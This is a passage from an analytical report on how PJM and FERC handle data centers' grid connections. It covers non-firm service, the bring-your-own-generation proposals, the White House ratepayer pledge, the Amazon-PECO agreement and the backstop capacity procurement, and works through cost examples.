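With **firm contract demand**, the data center could choose to reserve only 200 MW from the grid. PJM would buy capacity for those 200 MW and treat them like other firm service. FERC later tied the price to the network rate, so at Commonwealth Edison's rate the annual transmission charge would fall from about $127 million to $51 million. In return, the data center would give up any claim on the grid for the other 300 MW. If the gas plant tripped, automatic equipment would have to hold the data center's grid draw to 200 MW, and the rest of the servers would have to run on backup generators or shut down.

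**Non-firm contract demand** could cover some or all of the remaining 300 MW. The data center could draw this power from the grid at a lower price when the grid had spare capacity, but PJM could cut that supply before it cut supply to firm customers.

**Interim non-firm service** is for a data center that wants full network service but has to wait for new lines. Until the lines were finished, the data center could use whatever amount PJM judged safe. It would then convert to ordinary service.

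### Complaints from both sides

PJM filed its version on February 23, 2026. The DCC told FERC that the proposals "will not enable commercially viable arrangements", Utility Dive reported. Its main example was the interim service, under which PJM would treat the co-located plant as part of the region's general supply, so it could curtail even a data center that had brought enough generation to cover all of its own demand. The DCC also objected that PJM had not explained how it would make the cuts, yet would end a customer's service after one failure to comply. It also saw no workable way for a data center to increase its demand in phases.

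The market monitor thought PJM was offering too much. In its view, non-firm contract demand would give co-located generators "a subsidized low cost option" for backup, at the expense of customers who pay for the grid all year. It also asked who would get the interim service if data centers wanted more than the grid could safely provide.

These complaints are compatible, because a service can be too unpredictable for a developer to finance and still be priced too low for its use of the grid.

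FERC's order of June 18, 2026 gave the DCC much of the flexibility it wanted, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes. PJM had wanted customers to reserve enough service to cover their entire demand, and to use non-firm service only when their plant was out. FERC rejected both conditions and let customers reserve any amount of non-firm service, including 0 MW. It also allowed termination only after a second failure, not after the first. It told the transmission owners to price non-firm service below firm service, contrary to the monitor's view.

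PJM also won some protections. A customer cannot switch from firm to non-firm contract demand for five years, and must give 42 months' notice to end firm service, because PJM will have bought capacity for it. Equipment must physically limit how much power customers draw, because FERC doubted that penalties alone would be enough. PJM will cut interim and non-firm customers before it calls on pre-emergency demand response, as it had proposed for NCBL, so the DCC's complaint about the interim service still applies.

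FERC also restricted an older way of avoiding transmission charges. PJM had let customers subtract the output of generators on their own side of the meter from the demand used for billing, without any limit. A customer could pay very little for the grid and still draw power from it when its generator failed. FERC accepted a limit of 50 MW at each site. The 500 MW data center could subtract 50 MW and pay network charges on 450 MW, or choose one of the new services and accept a physical limit on its draw. Customers with contracts in place by December 18, 2025 keep the old rules for the length of those contracts.

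It is still unsettled what a data center should pay if it reserves 0 MW. It will pay for some support services based on its full demand, but FERC found too little evidence to add a charge for its general reliance on the grid. According to Troutman Energy Report, Commissioner Judy Chang agreed to wait but worried that such customers could shift transmission costs to others, and said she was ready to act if they did.

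Her concern and the monitor's depend largely on what happens when a plant fails. If the equipment works and PJM enforces the limits, a data center that has reserved nothing gets no backup, and a low charge is fair. If officials press PJM to keep the data center running, as PJM predicted in 2024, other customers will have paid for backup that the data center promised not to use.

PJM had asked to start the new services on June 1, 2029, to allow time for changes to its software and capacity market. Vistra and Constellation said that was too late, and FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date.

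### Does "bring your own generation" bring new generation?

Co-location concerns where a data center connects and does not settle whether anyone builds more supply. The DCC, the governors and the utilities addressed new supply in the third part of their *Joint Proposal For CIFP LLA*, a voluntary "bring your own generation" (BYOG) pathway. The document does not credit this part to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

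A large customer would sign a long-term power contract or make a similar financial commitment, and its state would direct a faster connection for the data center. PJM would study the power plant's connection within 90 days if the plant was close to the data center, or within 180 days if it was elsewhere in the same local capacity area. The sponsors marked these deadlines as still under discussion.

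The supply would have to match the data center's demand one for one in accredited capacity, including the reserve margin, as that demand grew. At the July 2026 auction's conversion factor, a 500 MW data center would need

500 MW × 0.9401 ≈ 470 MW

of accredited capacity, or roughly 600 MW of plant at PJM's average accreditation. That is a demanding standard if the plant is new. But the customer could also use

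- an expansion of an existing plant,
- a plant that had failed to sell its capacity in the previous auction,
- a plant that would otherwise retire, if an independent audit found a compelling economic case for retirement and the state approved, or
- a plant that switched to a more efficient fuel for economic reasons.

An expansion adds capacity. Keeping a retiring plant open usefully prevents a loss of capacity, but the region would then serve 500 MW of additional demand with the plants it has today. Without the audit, an owner could threaten to close a profitable plant to sell it to a data center. Switching fuel may add no capacity. A plant left out of the previous auction could help PJM meet its requirement, but it already exists.

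The fallback weakened the guarantee further. If the plant was not ready at the start of the delivery year, the data center could still connect by enrolling an equal amount of accredited capacity at emergency step 9A, just before manual load shed. That would help in the worst hours, but the data center would use other customers' supply the rest of the time. The proposal set no limit on how long this could last. Because the pathway was voluntary, a developer who did not want to pay for a plant could also connect in the ordinary way.

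So the pathway would reward new supply without guaranteeing it. The size of the reward is also uncertain, because PJM's studies are only one cause of delay. In a March 2026 letter to state legislators, PJM's interim chief executive wrote that about 54 GW of mostly renewable projects already had connection agreements (Mills, 2026). Many projects that clear PJM's review still struggle to get site permits. The joint proposal called for states and customers to work together on siting, which might help more than a 90-day study.

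PJM adopted a narrower measure, the Expedited Interconnection Track, which FERC approved in June 2026 (Howland, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*, 2026). The terms in the right-hand column come from *PJM Accepts First Expedited Interconnection Track Projects* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026).

| | Voluntary BYOG, as proposed | PJM's expedited track |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the supply | A large customer, through a contract | A plant developer with a state commitment to help with permits |
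| What qualifies | New, expanded and some existing plants | New or expanded capacity that can start within three years |
| Amount | Matched to the customer's demand | At least 250 MW accredited per project, up to ten projects a year in 2026 and 2027 |
| Speed | Studies in 90 or 180 days | A connection agreement expected within 10 months |
| Benefit to a data center | A faster connection | None specific to it |

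The expedited track is stricter about new supply, since a retained or converted plant cannot qualify unless it adds capacity. But it does not tie that supply to any data center. If PJM filled all 20 places with projects of the minimum size, the region would gain 5,000 MW of accredited capacity, but data centers could keep connecting without bringing any capacity of their own. Mills defended the limit of ten a year as a way to avoid delaying projects already waiting for study.

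PJM announced the first three projects in October 2026: two batteries and an upgrade to a gas plant, due in mid-2029. Together they have just over 2,100 MW of full capacity, but PJM will credit them with less.

On November 16, PJM moved closer to the companies' idea of connecting power plants and data centers faster by handling them together. Under its "Fast Energization" proposal, PJM would study both in a single process and cut the time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). It would also create new transmission services for large loads and require earlier financial commitments to weed out speculative projects. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reported that other grid operators filed their own plans, some with rules for customers that bring capacity.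 PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Under the plan, PJM would also tell states the cost of each group of grid upgrades for data centers, so they can decide whom to bill.

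## Who pays, and what the companies' promises to cover their costs include

The data center companies have promised to pay their own way. How much that protects other customers depends on which costs they mean, because a new data center can cause five:

1. its own connection, such as a substation that serves only that site
2. wider transmission upgrades, on lines that many customers share
3. the capacity PJM buys to cover its demand
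4. a higher capacity price for everyone else
5. lines or power plants left unused if the project shrinks or never opens

Paying for its own capacity does not compensate others for a higher price. At the July 2026 auction price, a data center that needs 500 MW of capacity pays about

500 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $59 million a year

If a data center's demand raised the capacity price by $10 per MW-day, all customers together would pay about $500 million more. Even if the data center paid its own bill in full, other customers would pay nearly all of that increase. When the price is at its cap, as it was in July, the extra cost comes through the backstop purchase instead.

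### What the monitor attributes to data centers

The market monitor estimates this effect by comparing the actual auction with a calculation that leaves out data center demand. The $9.3 billion increase it found for 2025/26 implies that the auction would have cost about $5.3 billion without data centers. Utility Dive reported that the monitor attributed $16.6 billion to existing and planned data centers across that auction and the next. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction* puts the figure for the December 2025 auction at $6.5 billion, including $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built.

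| Delivery years | Auction total | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 and 2026/27 | $30.8 billion | $16.6 billion | 54% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The price cap limits how far data centers' demand can raise the price, and therefore how much the monitor can attribute to them, so their falling share doesn't mean that they matter less. The estimates also leave out data centers' effect on energy prices, which the monitor expects to be substantial.

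However, this method can assign the same dollars to more than one cause. In a tight market, recalculating the price as if recently retired plants were still open would also produce a much lower figure. When PJM asked to extend the price cap, it cited plant retirements, state and federal policies and slow construction as well as rapid load growth, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). The monitor's figures are good evidence of how much data center demand added to the bill, given the available supply, but they don't establish that data centers alone caused the shortage.

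### What the companies have promised

The industry trade group's broadest statement on costs is in a June 30, 2026 letter to PJM from the Virginia State Corporation Commission and Data Center Coalition (2026). The letter describes DCC members as "fully committed to bearing the costs associated with serving their load", to protect existing customers from "any undue cost shifts".

That wording clearly includes a data center's connection and its own capacity. It less clearly includes higher prices for other customers, which may not be a cost of "serving" the data center, or the costs of a cancelled project, which has no load to serve. The word "undue" leaves room to argue that some cost shifts are fair. The DCC also cannot make commitments for its individual members.

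Amazon, Google and Microsoft made more specific commitments on March 4, 2026, when they signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed too, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The signers agreed to:

- build, bring or buy the new supply they need, from "new or otherwise additive power plants", and pay its full cost
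- pay for all the delivery upgrades their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs"
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not"
- invest in local jobs and training
- help grid operators in shortages, with backup generators where possible

The commitment on supply could help other customers the most, because a new plant that opens alongside a data center offsets the data center's demand in the auction. It is also stricter than the companies' 2025 proposals to PJM, which gave credit for contracts with existing plants. Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant, signed nine months before the pledge, would meet that standard only if it led to additional output.

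But the pledge sets no date for the new supply and does not require it to be in the same region as the data center. If a data center opened in 2028 and its power plant in 2032, other customers could pay a higher price for four years without the company breaking its pledge.

The White House's accompanying *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) is more sweeping. In it, the companies "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". Taken literally, that guarantee covers the higher capacity price. But neither document explains how to measure or refund an increase, and neither sets a penalty. Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* describes the pledge as non-binding.

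In July 2026 the White House added 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers to the pledge, MeriTalk reported. The sellers included the operating companies of American Electric Power, according to the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026). Adding utilities could matter more than adding developers, because utilities propose the retail rates that data centers pay. But the governors were all Republicans, and those of Virginia, Pennsylvania, Maryland and New Jersey were not among them.

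### Amazon's agreement with PECO

A contract is better evidence of what a company will pay than a pledge is. In September 2025, PECO, Exelon's utility in the Philadelphia area, asked FERC to approve an agreement with Amazon for a planned data center in Falls Township, Pennsylvania. Jaffe (2025) reported in *PJM’s monitor asks FERC to put the brakes on a deal* that the data center is one of two campuses in the state on which Amazon plans to spend $20 billion.

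Amazon would pay for the grid upgrades the site needs. It would also commit to a schedule for increasing its power use, post credit and guarantee PECO a certain amount of transmission revenue. For example, if it guaranteed $20 million a year and a half-empty data center produced only $12 million, Amazon would owe the other $8 million. If it abandoned the project, it would owe a termination fee from a published schedule. PECO redacted parts of its application, but another developer, Monarch Energy Development, estimated that the revenue guarantee could cost Amazon tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

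The market monitor accepted that these terms protect customers from important transmission risks. It asked FERC to reject the agreement anyway, because PECO had tested whether the wires could serve the data center, but nobody had tested whether PJM had enough generation. The agreement therefore did not address the capacity and energy costs that the data center could impose on customers across the region.

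The monitor was right about the omission, but PECO delivers power and does not control PJM's capacity price, so a contract with PECO is a poor way to solve a regional shortage. The monitor wanted to keep the data center off the grid until PECO could show there was enough supply for it. The following month, it made the same argument in its wider complaint, which FERC denied.

Monarch, which is developing a data center of up to 1,200 MW in Illinois, also objected. It feared that the terms would spread to other utilities and questioned whether the revenue guarantee was reasonable. Constellation asked FERC not to treat approval as a precedent. Terms that Amazon can accept may be too expensive for a smaller developer, so Amazon's consent doesn't show that the industry would accept them as a general rule.

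| Cost | DCC's statement | White House pledge | Amazon-PECO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own connection | Included in general terms | Included | Included |
| Wider transmission | Unclear | "Adequate" network upgrade costs | Upgrades needed for the site |
| Own capacity | Included in general terms | New supply at full cost | Not included |
| Higher price for others | Unclear | Guaranteed for households, with no means of enforcement | Not included |
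| Unused equipment | Not mentioned | Payment regardless of use | Shortfall payments and termination fees |

### Transmission beyond the site

The second row of the table is still in dispute at FERC. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered PJM and other grid operators to fix their rules for connecting large loads. The order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). A month later, consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). PJM's November plan to tell states what the upgrades cost would not require states to charge data centers for them.

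The Natural Resources Defense Council, which broadly supports the backstop purchase, objected that PJM had set no requirement for where the new power plants should be built. It told Energy-Storage.news that a data center in Virginia could pay for a plant in Ohio while customers throughout PJM paid for the long-distance lines between them. A company could then meet its commitment on new supply and still shift billions of dollars in transmission costs to other customers.

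### How the backstop purchase would work

In January 2026 the White House and the region's governors called for an emergency auction in which data center developers would contract for new supply. PJM's board planned instead to assign the costs to utilities and other suppliers, Utility Dive reported. The board said in July that PJM has no jurisdiction to bill individual data centers, so the states would have to act, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

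PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026) sets out the original design. Developers of new power plants, batteries or demand response offer capacity at a fixed price for up to 15 years, ending in May 2043. PJM accepts the offers that can start earliest, then the cheapest. The average price cannot exceed $555 per MW-day, though individual offers can.

An accepted plant must also offer its capacity in the regular auction at a price of zero, so that it is sure to sell. The backstop then settles the difference between its contract price and the auction price. For 500 MW at a contract price of $555, the annual amounts are

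500 MW × $555 × 365 days ≈ $101 million under the contract

500 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $59 million from the auction

which leaves about $42 million for the backstop charge. If the auction price later rose above $555, the plant would pay back the difference. If it stayed at $325, the charge would total about $630 million over 15 years.

PJM would divide the charge among zones according to their forecast load growth from 2026 to 2028 and keep those shares fixed for the term. Within each zone, the local utility would assign the megawatts to customers under whatever rules its state had adopted. If the utility made no assignment, PJM would spread the charge over all customers in the zone.

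Suppose new data centers account for 500 MW of a zone's 10,000 MW peak. If the state assigned them the whole charge, they would pay $42 million a year on top of their ordinary capacity bill. Under PJM's fallback, they would pay about $2 million and everyone else about $40 million. To keep their promise to cover their costs, the companies would have to pay that $40 million too, but only a state rule or a voluntary contract would require them to.

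Because the shares are fixed, there is also a risk that a zone will still owe the money for a data center cancelled after PJM signs the contracts. The Joint Consumer Advocates had warned about this in response to PJM's March draft, which they thought exposed existing customers to the cost of buying too much. New plants could also come too late, since a plant can qualify with a start date as late as June 2032, four years after the shortfall it is meant to fill. A plant that misses its promised date would owe 20% of its contract price, or about $20 million a year for 500 MW at $555. PJM would cancel the contract after three years of delay.

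Data center companies can avoid much of this by signing contracts themselves. In June 2026, PJM began a matchmaking process to pair large customers with new suppliers, and each qualifying megawatt the customers sign for reduces the amount PJM has to buy. These contracts are a practical way for the companies that signed the White House pledge to fulfil it.

### The companies' shorter contracts

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three power plant owners had proposed a smaller backstop in November 2025. Besides the trigger at 98% of the reliability requirement, their proposal limited contracts to seven years, and PJM would accept offers for shorter contracts first. The backstop would expire after the 2031/32 auction.

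At $555 per MW-day, payments for 500 MW would total about $709 million over seven years, compared with $1.5 billion over 15 years. The shorter term would reduce the losses if demand failed to appear, but it might not be long enough to finance a new plant. The proposal by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three plant owners, Calpine, Constellation and Talen, would also have admitted some expensive existing plants and ordinary demand response. It did not assign the cost to data centers or to any other group of customers.

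Now that utilities have lowered their forecasts, the 98% trigger would affect whether PJM buys anything. Jefferies' low estimate of the shortfall is 630 MW, about 0.4% of the requirement. PJM would buy nothing under the companies' design but would still try to close the gap under its own.

The cap on the regular auction price also affects who pays. In April 2026 FERC extended the cap of about $325 and the floor of about $175 to the 2028/29 and 2029/30 auctions. The DCC supported an extension, while the six companies listed one only as something to consider later. The cap protects households, but it gives data centers the same discount. Without it, the July price would have been almost exactly $555, and a data center that needs 500 MW would have paid about $42 million more. A backstop charge assigned to data centers would offset that discount.

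### FERC's objections and PJM's revised plan

On September 29, 2026, FERC accepted the backstop proposal but suspended it for five months. FERC opened a hearing on written evidence about how PJM would allocate the costs, what a departing utility would owe, and how much collateral suppliers would have to post. It also encouraged PJM to skip the hearing by filing a better proposal, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026).

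PJM had wanted suppliers to post collateral of $1.5 million for each megawatt of their obligation, or $750 million for 500 MW. That is about 18 times the $42 million annual charge in the example above. A supplier might have had to post the collateral before it knew which customers would reimburse the charge.

The Department of Energy joined the dispute on October 8, urging PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). It also suggested that PJM track whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled, so that the costs go to the customers responsible (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026). This would address a gap in the original design, which kept a zone's share the same whatever happened to its projects.

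PJM filed its revision on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) describes a lower collateral rate and a new way of dividing the costs. PJM would measure growth in large loads from the actual summer peak of 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29, and utilities would have to report how much of that growth was firm. Howland reported that the consulting firm ICF thought the changes reduced the risk to utilities.

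The new method ties each zone's bill more closely to its data centers, but PJM still cannot charge the data centers directly. The method also gives utilities a reason to be cautious about which data centers they report. If a utility left out a data center that later opened, its zone would pay too little and other zones would pay too much.

FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so it would have until late December 2026. If it approves, PJM will take offers from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and announce the results on May 10. PJM had meant to finish before the December 2026 auction for 2029/30, but that auction will now go ahead without backstop plants.

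In their June letter, the DCC and Virginia's regulator promised model rules that would assign backstop costs to the large customers whose demand makes the purchase necessary. This promise is more useful than the DCC's general promise to bear its members' costs, because a state could turn the rules into an enforceable rate. But the deadline for the rules is January 1, 2028, 11 months after the deadline the DCC and the regulator set for model rules on interruptible service. PJM expects to sign up suppliers almost eight months before the 2028 deadline, so the states have less time than this schedule suggests.

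The first charges could begin in June 2028, so a state that waited for the model would have five months to hold a rate case and adopt its own version. A state that missed the date or chose not to adopt the rules could leave its households paying under PJM's fallback.
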